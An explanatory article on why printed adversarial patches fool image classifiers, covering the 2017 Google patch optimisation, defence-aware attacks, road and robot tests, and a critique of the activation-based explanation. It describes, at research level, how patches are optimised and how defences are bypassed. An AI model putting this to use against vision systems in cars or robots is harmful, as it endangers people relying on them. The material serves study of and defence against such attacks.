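# Why physical adversarial patches overwhelm convolutional networks

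## Convolutional networks, activations and adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small printed pattern that changes how an image classifier labels an entire scene. The classifier assigns each photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "banana", "toaster" or "school bus". When the patch lies next to a banana, the classifier outputs the class the attacker chose in advance. Five researchers at Google described a general method for making such patches in 2017. In 2019 Xu, Yu and Chen proposed that the patches work because their colours and shapes are unrestricted, which lets them drive neurons in the network to abnormally large outputs. On this account, these outputs override those from the real object, and the network cannot check whether a large output comes from anything meaningful. Testing this explanation requires knowing what a neuron outputs and how those outputs determine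 the class.

### From pixels to a class

Most classifiers in the early patch literature are convolutional neural networks. One widely used example, ResNet-50, has 50 layers. Its input is a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total.

The first operation is convolution. A filter is a small block of weights that the network acquired in training; the first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 of them, each 7 pixels wide and 7 high. The network slides each filter across the photograph. At every stop it multiplies each weight by the colour value underneath and adds up the products:

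$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

Here $b$ is a constant that also comes from training. The sum is large when the pixels match the pattern of the weights, bright where the weights are positive and dark where they are negative. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half therefore gives a large sum at a vertical edge. The sum also grows with contrast. Doubling every difference between light and dark doubles the sum, apart from $b$.

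A second operation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, which measures how strongly the neuron responds and has no upper limit. Each filter is applied at every position, so its activations form a grid called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern appears. The next layer applies its own filters to all of these feature maps together, so its neurons respond to combinations of edges. Neurons in later layers respond to combinations of those combinations. The grids get smaller and the number of filters increases in deeper layers.

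After the last convolutional layer ResNet-50 has a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, with 2,048 activations at each. This is the final feature map. The 2,048 activations at one position, taken together, are the feature vector $f_{ij}$ of that position, and the length of the vector is its feature norm:

$$\lVert f_{ij} \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_k f_{ij,k}^2}$$

The norm gives a single figure for how strongly the network responds at one spot, whatever it is responding to there.

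Each position depends on a window of the photograph, its receptive field. The window widens with every layer because a deeper filter combines neighbouring positions, each with its own window. At the last layer of ResNet-50 it is wider than the photograph, so in principle a patch in one corner can alter all 49 feature vectors. In practice, pixels near the middle of the window have most of the influence, so the effective receptive field, the part of the input that substantially affects a position, is much smaller. *PatchGuard* (2020), a defence against patches, uses networks with deliberately small receptive fields, so that a patch can corrupt only a limited number of local features.

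The remaining steps turn 49 feature vectors into one class. Global average pooling takes the mean of each of the 2,048 features over all positions:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} f_{ij,k}$$

This discards the location of every response and keeps only its average size; how far a few extreme positions can pull that average is a question of arithmetic for the next section. A linear layer then computes a raw score, or logit, for each class $c$:

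$$s_c = \sum_k W_{ck}\, g_k + b_c$$

The weight $W_{ck}$ expresses how much feature $k$ counts for or against the class. Last comes softmax, which converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{c'}}}$$

Softmax probabilities always add up to one, so a classifier that uses softmax cannot assign both "banana" and "toaster" a probability near 100%. A patch that raises the probability of "toaster" must lower the total probability of the other classes. The exponential in softmax also turns a modest lead in the logits into near-certainty. With only two classes, a lead of 3.5 gives a probability of 97%, and a lead of 4.6 gives 99%.

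VGG16 and VGG19, two older convolutional networks that Brown and his co-authors attacked, skip the averaging and feed all positions of the final feature map into further layers of weights.

### What sets a patch apart

The earliest adversarial examples made only faint changes to an image. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) give the usual formulation, which is to find the smallest perturbation $\delta$ for which the classifier's label for $x + \delta$ differs from its label for the photograph $x$. A norm measures the size of $\delta$. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean distance between the two images, the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the $L_0$ norm is the number of pixels that differ. Attacks of this type usually change every pixel slightly. A single noise pattern can work on many photographs.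 *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) considers patterns that change the label of at least 80% of images and have a norm about 4% of the average image's.

A patch replaces pixels instead of nudging them. In the notation of Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, the altered image is

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot R(\delta; T), \qquad S(\delta) < \rho$$

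The patch is now $\delta$, and the transformation $T$ sets its position, rotation and skew. $R(\delta; T)$ is the patch as it appears in the frame after $T$ is applied. The mask $M$ is one where the patch covers the scene and zero elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the photograph outside the patch, and the second adds the patch. The only constraint is that the area $S(\delta)$ stays below a budget $\rho$. Within that area, each colour value can be anything from darkest to brightest.

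A common limit for faint perturbations allows each colour value to move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers only about 5% of a ResNet-50 input, but if it shifts each value beneath it by half the range, it changes the image by about three and a half times as much, in Euclidean distance, as the largest perturbation within that limit.

Most physical attacks use conspicuous patches, mainly because fainter patterns can be lost between the digital file and the camera image. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traces the losses to two stages that a purely digital attack skips. First, the attacker has to manufacture the pattern, and a coarse printer or rough paper destroys detail. Then a camera with a limited sensor has to capture it under particular light, from some distance and angle. A perturbation of a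 few colour steps can vanish at either stage.

Attacks also differ in their goals. A targeted attack makes the classifier output one chosen class, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. A universal patch works on many images and at many locations, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance. Object detectors are networks that draw a box around each object and name it. Attacks on them usually use a hiding patch, which makes the detector miss a person or traffic sign in plain view. An appearing attack instead makes the detector report an object that isn't there.

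The attacker's knowledge of the network matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute exactly how each pixel of the patch affects each logit. A black-box attacker lacks this access but can, for example, optimise the patch on a different network and hope that it also works on the target. Guesmi and colleagues call these transfer attacks "grey-box", though many papers, including the one from Google, call them "black-box".

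An attacker may also know about the defence. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, define an adaptive attack as one designed with full knowledge of the defence mechanism. "Defence-aware" is a plainer name, and some authors also call this white-box. How well a defence works can depend on whether the attacker knows about it. For instance, one defence in their benchmark finds patches by their abrupt pixel changes and smooths those regions. It stops ordinary patches fairly well, but an attacker who knows about it can add a smoothness term to the optimisation and get past it more easily.

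### The patch of 2017

The recipe from Google is the work of Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. They wrote $A(p, x, l, t)$ for the image that results from applying a transformation $t$ (a rotation or a change of scale) to the patch $p$ and pasting it into the photograph $x$ at location $l$. The patch they sought is the one that makes the following objective as large as possible:

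$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{target class} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the expectation, or average over random draws. Each draw consists of a photograph $x$ from a collection $X$ of training images, a transformation $t$ from a range $T$, and a location $l$ from the set $L$ of possible places in the image.

The optimisation is a loop that changes the patch and keeps the network's weights fixed. In each pass, the computer selects new photographs, pastes the current patch into each at a random place, size and angle, and runs the network on them. It then computes how the log-probability of "toaster" would change with each pixel of the patch, and adjusts the pixels slightly to increase it.

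The expectation steers the optimisation towards patterns that work against any background in $X$ and at any placement in $L$. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with certain pixels, or only beside a banana, scores well on a few draws but poorly on average. The logarithm strengthens this effect by giving more weight to images where the patch still fails. Raising the target's probability from 1% to 10% on such an image adds 2.3 to the objective, whereas raising it from 90% to 99% on an easy one adds less than 0.1.

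Printing and photographing a sticker is largely equivalent to one more draw from $T$, because the sticker appears at a slightly different size and angle, somewhere in the frame. Yuan and Zhang (2026) later isolated this effect in *AdvScene* by reconstructing real scenes in three dimensions from photographs, embedding patches in them, and rendering the result from many viewpoints. Patches optimised without random transformations had almost no effect away from the view they were made for. Geometric transformations such as rotation, scaling and perspective accounted for most of the improvement, while training on blur, noise and image compression alone left the success rate close to zero. Brown and colleagues had varied only geometry, through translation, scaling and rotation, which seems to matter most.

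Their digital experiments used five networks that had learned the ImageNet classes, ImageNet being a large public collection of labelled photographs: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared four conditions:

- a white-box ensemble attack, with one patch optimised on all five networks together and scored by its average success across them;
- a white-box attack that optimised and scored a patch on a single network;
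- a black-box attack, with a patch optimised on four networks and scored on the fifth;
- a control, in which they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster.

The researchers tested each patch size on 400 randomly chosen images, placing the patch at a random location in each. All the optimised patches were far more effective than a picture of a toaster at moving the networks towards "toaster". The picture is an important control because a photograph with a toaster pasted into it does contain a toaster, so "toaster" would be a defensible answer.

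Brown and colleagues noted that changing one pixel can be enough to fool a classifier on 32 × 32 images if the attacker tailors the change to one image and one network and accepts any wrong answer. A universal patch needs to be significantly larger, because it has to produce a chosen class on any image, at any location, on a network the attacker never saw. The researchers also made disguised patches, including one resembling a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, which are relevant to whether a patch has to look meaningless.

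For the physical test, the team printed a patch on a standard colour printer and laid it on a table with a banana and a notebook. VGG16 classified the photograph without the patch as "banana" with 97% confidence and the one with the patch as "toaster" with 99%. These figures come from a single pair of photographs, and the test was white-box because VGG16 was one of the five networks used to make the patch. The printed patch also had some effect on Demitasse, an image-recognition app from another developer, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. The team suggested that this may be because they had not optimised the colours for printing. Unknown differences between the app's network and the five known ones could also explain it, and the test does not separate the two explanations.

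Brown and colleagues explained the result by salience. A training photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so to do well the network must learn to identify the most salient item in the frame, the one the label most likely names. The patch exploits this by being far more salient to the network than any real-world object, so the network classifies the image by the patch rather than the banana. From this account, they predicted that a detector or segmentation network, which labels each region separately, would classify a toaster patch as a toaster and leave its labels for the rest of the image unchanged.

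### Patches against current systems

Work from 2025 and 2026 indicates that patches remain a practical threat to modern vision systems, though their success depends heavily on the camera's position and on the system around the network. Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and photographed each from about 300 viewpoints. The patches fooled the classifier in 45% of the pictures. At distances under a metre, the success rate fell from 63% nearly head-on to 0.2% at more than 45 degrees to the side. The classifier was a vision transformer, which compares parts of the image with one another instead of sliding filters across it, so the weakness extends beyond convolutional networks.

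Undefended detectors do no better. Zheng and colleagues tested hiding patches on 11 detectors. Under attack, the average precision for detecting people, a score from 0 to 100 that rises with correct boxes and falls with false ones, was 31. The best defences restored it to about 76, though defence-aware attacks substantially weakened several of the defences tested.

Road tests give a more mixed picture. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success for printed patches against research detectors in real scenes. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four commercial vehicle models past signs carrying hiding patches, without access to the vehicles' software. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source network and vehicle, 28 failed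 in every run. The other two succeeded in every run; both targeted stop signs and the same vehicle model. Part of the reason may lie outside the network. Three of the four models remembered a detected sign until the car had passed it, so a single second of correct detection was enough to defeat a hiding patch. The attacks dated from 2018 to 2022, so newer patches might do better.

Robots are the newest target of adversarial patches. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which a robot-control model completed 95.5% of its tasks with a clean view and 35% with an optimised patch under one of the objects. A random patch cut the figure to 62%, so more than half of the drop came from the mere presence of an unfamiliar square. On a second model, to which the attackers had no access, the random patch reduced success only from 99% to 92%, but the same optimised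 patch cut it to 42%.

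## The argument that neurons respond to patterns without meaning

Brown and his co-authors attributed the success of their patch to its salience but did not explain what makes a pattern salient to a network. Xu, Yu and Chen proposed an explanation based on activations in *DoPa* (2019), a workshop abstract on detecting physical attacks. *LanCe* (2019), their longer paper, repeats the argument in nearly the same words and uses it to motivate a defence that checks the source of strong activations.

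The argument has four premises:

1. A patch causes abnormally large activations.
2. These activations override those from the real object.
3. The patch can cause them because its colours and shapes don't have to depict anything.
4. The network cannot tell whether a strong activation comes from a meaningful source or a meaningless one.

Xu and colleagues support these premises unevenly. Their only evidence for the abnormally large activations is one chart comparing the last convolutional layer's activations for an attacked image and its original. They give no figures for the difference and don't say how typical it is. They assume that the patch's activations override the object's, but never measure how much each contributes to the class score. Their one experiment on the argument concerns the other two premises, the role of unrestricted colours and shapes and the network's inability to recognise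 meaning. They introduce this inability as an "assumption" and conclude from the experiment that they can "prove" it.

### Activation maximisation

The experiment uses activation maximisation, a technique for constructing an image to which a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. Xu and colleagues write $A_i^l(X)$ for the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ when the input is the image $X$. The image they want, and the rule for approaching it, are

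$$V(N_i^l) = \arg\max_X A_i^l(X), \qquad X \leftarrow X + \eta\,\frac{\partial A_i^l(X)}{\partial X}$$

The derivative gives, for every pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Each step moves all pixels in the direction that raises the activation, by an amount that depends on the step size $\eta$, and then computes the derivative again. A similar loop produces adversarial patches, but it optimizes a class probability instead of one neuron's activation and can change only a small region instead of the whole image.

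When a first-layer neuron's activation is positive, it equals $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, so its derivative with respect to pixel $x_i$ is the weight $w_i$. Each step of the rule therefore adds a faint copy of the filter to the image and raises the activation by $\eta \sum_i w_i^2$. The activation grows without end unless the search keeps colour values within the range of a real image. With that limit, the search stops at an image with full brightness under every positive weight and full darkness under every negative one. Edges in photographs rarely have that much contrast, so even a plain edge detector responds most strongly to an image that a camera seldom records.

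In deeper layers the derivative changes as the image changes, and the steps tend to pile up fine, high-contrast detail that looks like noise to a person. Researchers who want to learn what a neuron detects usually add a regulariser, a term or operation that steers the search towards images resembling photographs. The search then maximises

$$A_i^l(X) - \lambda R(X)$$

where $R(X)$ is large for unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tried several such operations. One multiplied the image by a constant just below one at every step, which shrinks any contrast that the search doesn't keep rebuilding. Others blurred the image slightly or set its faintest pixels to zero. More blurring made some of the images clearer to people, but many classes then never reached 99% confidence.

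### An activation of 3.5 against 110

Xu and colleagues ran activation maximisation with and without regularisers, which included what they describe as hand-engineered references to natural images. The three patterns they obtained with regularisers contained recognisable objects and had an average activation of 3.5. They recognised nothing in the three patterns obtained without regularisers, which had an average activation of 110, about 31 times as high. They took this as proof that neurons cannot distinguish meaningful from meaningless input.

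An increase was to be expected, though, whatever the neurons detect. Removing a constraint can never lower a maximum, just as the highest point in a country cannot be lower than the highest point beside one of its roads. If $X_{\text{free}}$ is the best image of all and $X_{\text{reg}}$ is the best one under a regulariser, then

$$A(X_{\text{free}}) = \max_X A(X) \ge A(X_{\text{reg}})$$

This holds for any function, including a neuron that responds only to pictures a person would call a toaster. Without a regulariser, the search might end at a toaster in garish colours and extreme contrast, and the activation would be at least as high as before. The rise from 3.5 to 110 is therefore compatible with a neuron that is highly sensitive to meaning.

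The appearance of the patterns is better evidence than the numbers. If the neurons responded less to meaningless input, an unrestricted search should have produced recognisable images. It produced unrecognisable ones, so the neurons' optima, or at least the best images the search found, are not natural images. That part of the conclusion holds, but only for three patterns.

The inequality predicts only the direction of the change, so it doesn't explain why the increase was 31-fold. But the size of that increase is hard to interpret, because Xu and colleagues don't name the network, the layer or the neurons. Their papers mention Inception-V3, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 only in the evaluation of the defence. Activations have no common unit, so a value of 110 could be extreme in one layer and ordinary in another.

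The update rule also has no step that keeps colours within a displayable range, and Xu and colleagues don't mention one. If they used no limit, the figure of 110 partly reflects how long they let the search run. Even with a limit, regularisers reduce contrast and fine detail as well as making patterns more recognisable. Since activations grow with contrast, some of the difference may come from contrast rather than from whether anyone can recognise an object. A fairer comparison would match the recognisable and unrecognisable patterns for contrast and detail.

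The experiment falls short of supporting the claim about patches in two more ways. Xu and colleagues call 110 abnormal without reporting the strongest activations that real photographs produce in the same neurons. If some photographs reached 60, 110 would be less than twice the natural maximum. They also optimised whole images, whereas a patch covers only a small part of one. A neuron in an early layer depends on so few pixels that a patch could cover all of them, but a neuron in the last layer may depend on the entire photograph. Without knowing which layer the neurons are in, readers cannot judge how much of the 110 a patch could reproduce. The activations that real patches cause would have to be measured directly.

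### How far natural images fall short

Researchers have made the missing comparison with photographs for other networks. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found a large gap between the activations that natural images and feature visualisations (images made by activation maximisation) cause in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

They demonstrated the gap by adding a second unit to each of the 512 units in one layer. Each added unit had a strongly negative constant $b$, which they set from the largest activation observed on natural images. The added unit responded only when the activation rose above that level, so it stayed inactive for every natural image. The altered network was exactly as accurate as the original on ImageNet's validation photographs, but activation maximisation now produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units, unrelated to what they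 normally detect. The method depends on feature visualisations producing higher activations than natural images throughout the layer.

This supports Xu and colleagues on where the optimum lies but weakens the contrast they drew. Geirhos and colleagues used standard software that randomly shifts, rescales and rotates the image between steps, which is a common form of regularisation, so regularised images can also activate neurons more strongly than natural ones. The 3.5 in the earlier test might be higher or lower than the values photographs produce in those neurons, so it cannot be used as a normal baseline for judging 110 abnormal.

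The gap also depends on training, so it is not a fixed property of convolutional neurons. In a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial perturbations of up to 4 of 255 colour steps, the two ranges of activations were closer together. For some units, a natural image caused a slightly higher activation than the feature visualisation did. The visualisation was not the true maximum in those cases, because an unrestricted search also includes natural images.

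A second experiment compared activations throughout a network instead of at a single unit. For ten ImageNet classes, Geirhos and colleagues generated feature visualisations for the class's output unit in Inception-V1 and selected photographs that the network classified correctly. At each layer, they ordered the activations from weakest to strongest and measured how similar the order was for the two kinds of image. They scaled this similarity so that photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. Visualisations scored roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a synthetic "cat" image produced activations about as different from a cat photograph's as a pizza photograph would. The similarity rose only in the last third.

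Ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't account for this. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs of objects outside all the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, the activations for two such photographs of the same kind of object were still much more alike than those for a visualisation and a photograph.

The result gives some support to the premise that networks don't check where a strong response comes from, since the output unit responds strongly even when the earlier layers are in an unusual state. But convolutional networks can learn to tell feature visualisations from photographs. For another demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network with six convolutional layers to do this, and it classified 99.49% of unseen images correctly. Standard classifiers aren't trained to make this distinction.

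Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit on what can be inferred from a unit's optimum. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest activation and the two images that produce them, and wants to predict its activation on a new image. A guess halfway between the extremes is never wrong by more than half the range, and for neural networks in general, no method based on this information can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there is another with the same extremes and the same two images for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some input. An activation of 110 on an optimised image therefore guarantees nothing about the activation on a printed patch. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be more predictable. In experiments that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, people who saw feature visualisations could tell better than chance which of two photographs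 activated a unit strongly.

### Unrecognisable images with confident labels

Driving a neuron to its maximum activation matters for a patch attack only if it changes the class the network predicts. Nguyen and colleagues tested this more directly in 2014 by searching for images that a network would assign to a class with high confidence. They used AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. It mislabelled 42.6% of test images, a high error rate by later standards.

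Nguyen and colleagues mainly used an evolutionary algorithm. It kept the best image found so far for each of the 1,000 classes, randomly changed one of them, and used the result to replace the best image for any class on which it scored higher. One version of the algorithm changed individual pixels, and the other changed a small formula that computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Such formulas tend to produce symmetrical and repetitive patterns. The researchers also measured AlexNet's confidence on 50,000 real photographs.

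| Images | Median confidence |
|---|---|
| All photographs | 60.3% |
| Photographs labelled correctly | 86.7% |
| Photographs labelled wrongly | 33.7% |
| Evolved pixel by pixel | 21.6% |
| Evolved from formulas | 88.1% |

People who didn't know the intended class would not have recognised it in the formula-based images, yet AlexNet classified these images with about the same confidence as photographs it labelled correctly. This result is stronger evidence that a network may fail to discount a meaningless pattern than the comparison of 3.5 and 110, because it concerns the network's final output. It doesn't show that the activations were abnormally large, since one logit only has to be modestly higher than the others to produce near-certainty.

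The figures also complicate the claim that freedom from constraints produces strong responses. The pixel-by-pixel search was less constrained, as it could in principle reach every image that a formula could draw, so its true maximum was at least as high. Yet after four times as many generations it reached a median of only 21.6%, although it exceeded 99% for 45 classes. Strong responses also depend on whether the optimiser can find a strong pattern, and regular shapes made that easier.

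Gradient ascent, which follows the derivative as activation maximisation does, was more effective. Without a regulariser, Nguyen and colleagues continued until the confidence reached 99.99%, which corresponds to a logit lead of about 9.2 over all other classes combined. With the regulariser that shrinks contrast, the images became somewhat more recognisable and the average confidence was still 98.6%, a lead of about 4.2. The ratio of about two between these leads cannot be compared with the 31-fold difference that Xu and colleagues found, because the unregularised search stopped at a preset confidence and could have gone higher. But the regularised images show that a pattern can receive almost all of the probability without complete freedom of colour and shape.

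Many of the evolved images also contained meaningful features. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish against the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from these images, the network's confidence often fell slightly. Independently trained networks responded to some of the same features. When the researchers evolved images on one AlexNet and tested them on another that differed only in its random starting weights, the second network gave the same label in about 64% of cases. Both networks were at least 99% confident in only about 6% of cases, so a large part of the fine detail was specific to one network.

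Nguyen and colleagues then tried to remove the weakness by adding 9,000 of the fooling images to the training set as a separate class and training a new AlexNet. Formula-based evolution against this network reached a median confidence of 11.7%, down from 88.1%. The same approach failed on a smaller network for handwritten digits, where evolution still produced high-confidence errors after 15 rounds of retraining.

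The retrained ImageNet network had improved, but it had apparently learned the visual style of the formula method rather than how to recognise meaningless pictures. People on a public website had used the same method to breed pictures that they found recognisable. When Nguyen and colleagues showed the network 70 of these, it put 45 in the fooling class.

Their explanation was that a classifier learns only $p(y \mid X)$, the probability of each label given an image. Training draws boundaries between classes, and photographs can occupy only a small part of the region on one side of a boundary. The classifier assigns high confidence to a synthetic image deep inside such a region, even if it resembles no training image. A model that also learned $p(X)$, the probability of the image itself, could discount the label for an improbable image. This would be one form of the check that Xu and colleagues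 consider missing, but it may be unreliable, because researchers later found that models of $p(X)$ sometimes assign high probability to unfamiliar images.

### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such regions of high confidence extend without limit in ReLU networks. The theorem covers convolutional and residual layers with average or max pooling, the components of networks like ResNet-50.

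The proof starts with the set of ReLUs that are active for a given image. While this set stays the same, the network up to the logits reduces to one linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$. The possible sets of active ReLUs divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.

Now multiply every pixel of an image $x$ by a factor $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ grow. The scaled image moves along a straight line, and because the regions are finite in number and convex, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class $c$ is

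$$s_c(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_c \cdot x + a_c$$

where $v_c$ is the row of $V$ for that class. The lead of class $k$ over class $r$ is $\alpha (v_k - v_r)\cdot x + a_k - a_r$. If $k$ has the largest value of $v \cdot x$, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax turns a growing lead into certainty:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The theorem holds for almost every starting image, including noise, as long as no two rows of $V$ in a region are identical. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak.

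A photograph can be scaled only a short way along that line, because its pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. A pixel at 0.5 can only double before it reaches the limit, and an image that contains one fully white pixel cannot be brightened this way at all. Hein and colleagues accept that the theorem "does not directly apply" to images for this reason. A printed patch has an even narrower range, because paper and ink reproduce neither perfect black nor perfect white. The theorem helps explain why nothing in a ReLU network automatically damps a strong response, but it doesn't guarantee that any pattern within the permitted colours will cause one.

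How confident a network is on unfamiliar images depends partly on its training. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class the same probability on images of random noise, but the networks still made confident predictions on images close to the noise. They then changed each noise image by up to 0.3 at every pixel, looking for the version that produced the most confident prediction, and trained on the worst one they could find. This considerably reduced confidence on unfamiliar images and left accuracy on the original task about the same.

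Other designs don't have the defect in the first place. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, an older type of classifier, give almost equal probabilities to all classes far from the training data. Each unit in such a network computes

$$e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

where $x_l$ is a stored training example and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the response fades with distance. The output is highest when the input equals the training example, so activation maximisation on that unit would simply return the example. A unit whose strongest input is unnatural is therefore a consequence of particular design choices. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a remedy for ordinary networks in the form of an extra class. Its authors proved that arbitrarily high confidence cannot occur with this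 class present and that, in ReLU networks, the extra class dominates the original ones far from the data.

### The same experiment on macaque neurons

Experiments on biological neurons can help check whether a visual system must lack an ability if the images that most activate its neurons look meaningless. Neuroscientists have run close equivalents of activation maximisation on macaques, whose visual system resembles the human one.

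Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, studied V4, an area in the middle of the visual pathway, in monkeys. They modelled the neurons at each recording site with an artificial network and synthesised images that, according to the model, would strongly activate a chosen site. When the monkeys saw these images, activity at the targeted sites rose beyond naturally occurring levels.

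"Natural" here is relative to the set of images used for comparison. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes a public dataset of this type, with recordings from three macaques. Its natural-style set had 640 grey-scale images, each showing one of 64 computer-rendered objects, such as an animal, a chair or a face, against a random natural background. The monkeys saw every image 31 to 51 times, and the researchers counted each site's spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. A set of 640 images may well miss the strongest natural stimulus for a given site. The more recent *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* searches much more widely, using gradient ascent in computer models of V1 and V4 neurons and screening over a million naturalistic images. Xu and colleagues' experiment needed a comparison of this kind.

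In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded from inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area important for recognising objects, while awake macaques looked at synthetic images. Instead of modelling the neuron, they used a genetic algorithm that kept the images that caused the most firing and recombined them into new ones. The evolved images activated the neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. Some resembled animals or people familiar to the monkey, while others fitted no clear category.

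A generative network drew these images and loosely restricted the search, somewhat as a regulariser does. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a later study with the same generator, the network could produce images that resemble no particular object, as well as a vast range of contours, colours and textures. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) applied the same search to units of convolutional networks as stand-ins for biological neurons, so the technique can be used on both.

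Even when images are natural, a neuron's responses correspond poorly to what a person would say the images mean. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* notes that most neurons in visual cortex respond strongly to pictures with little or no semantic relationship. For example, one neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Its authors say such neurons may detect features smaller than any object category, which recur across unrelated scenes.

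Unlike a ReLU's output, a biological neuron's firing rate has an upper limit. The macaque results therefore match the direction of the difference between 3.5 and 110, but they give no reason to expect a difference of similar size. A limit on each neuron's response could itself offer some protection, because it restricts how far one strong signal can outweigh the others.

Macaques recognise objects well, even though the strongest known stimuli for some of their neurons are synthetic images that depict nothing. If such images proved that a visual system cannot distinguish meaningful from meaningless input, they would prove this of macaques too. A single neuron, biological or artificial, measures how well an image matches some pattern, which need not be an object. Any ability to judge meaning would have to come from many neurons together, and neither *DoPa* nor *LanCe* tests that. The macaque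 recordings don't establish that the animals have this ability either, because Bashivan, Ponce and their colleagues measured neural activity, not whether the monkeys mistook a synthetic pattern for a real object.

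## How a small patch outweighs the rest of the image

Xu and colleagues assumed that a patch's activations override those of the real object. This can be checked with arithmetic in networks that end in global average pooling, such as ResNet-50, because the class score is an exact sum of contributions from the positions of the final feature map.

### The class score as an average

Putting the pooled features into the formula for the logit and swapping the order of the two sums gives

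$$s_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} m_c(i,j) + b_c, \qquad m_c(i,j) = \sum_k W_{ck}\, f_{ij,k}$$

Apart from the constant $b_c$, $m_c(i,j)$ is the score that position $(i,j)$ would give class $c$ if it were the whole image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used these contributions to draw heat maps of the regions that count towards a class. *PatchGuard* calls the contributions local logits.

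A mean gives every contribution the same weight, here 1/49, however extreme it is, so raising one contribution by 4,900 raises the logit by 100. A median, by contrast, would stay within the range of the clean values as long as the patch controlled fewer than 25 of the 49 positions.

Suppose that every position of a clean photograph contributes 1 to the true class and 0 to the attacker's target. A patch then takes over $m$ positions, where the true class now gets 0 and the target gets $v$. The target wins if $mv > 49 - m$, so the patch needs

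$$v > \frac{49 - m}{m}$$

| Positions the patch controls | Contribution needed at each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48 |
| 4 | 11.25 |
| 16 | 2.06 |
| 25 | 0.96 |

A patch can therefore outweigh the object with a very strong response at a few positions or a moderate one at many. With 4 positions, it needs more than eleven times the object's contribution per position, which would be abnormal by most standards. With 16 it needs about twice as much, and with 25 it needs no more than the object does. So the fact that a patch overrides the object doesn't prove that its activations are abnormally large.

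The threshold is often lower in real images. If the object occupies only 10 positions and the background contributes nothing, a patch on 4 background positions must contribute just over 2.5 at each. Class weights can also be negative, so the same features can raise the target score and lower the true class score. If each of the 4 patched positions in the original example adds $v$ to the target score and subtracts $v$ from the true class score, the threshold drops from 11.25 to about 5.6.

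Small patches work better for some target classes than for others. In *LaVAN* (2018), Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg made universal patches that covered 2% of the image and left the main object uncovered. On photographs of bananas, their "baseball" patch succeeded 98% of the time and their "volcano" patch 6%. They tentatively suggested that a class with large-scale structure is harder to evoke in a small area than one the network can recognise from local detail.

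A minority of positions with large logits also determines how the network labels a clean photograph. When *PatchGuard* took the class with the highest logit at each position of ResNet-50's final feature map, 59.9% of these local predictions were wrong on unaltered ImageNet photographs. The full network still labels about 76% of such photographs correctly, because positions that show something distinctive contribute more than those that don't strongly favour any class. A patch exploits the same property that lets the network recognise a small object in a large scene.

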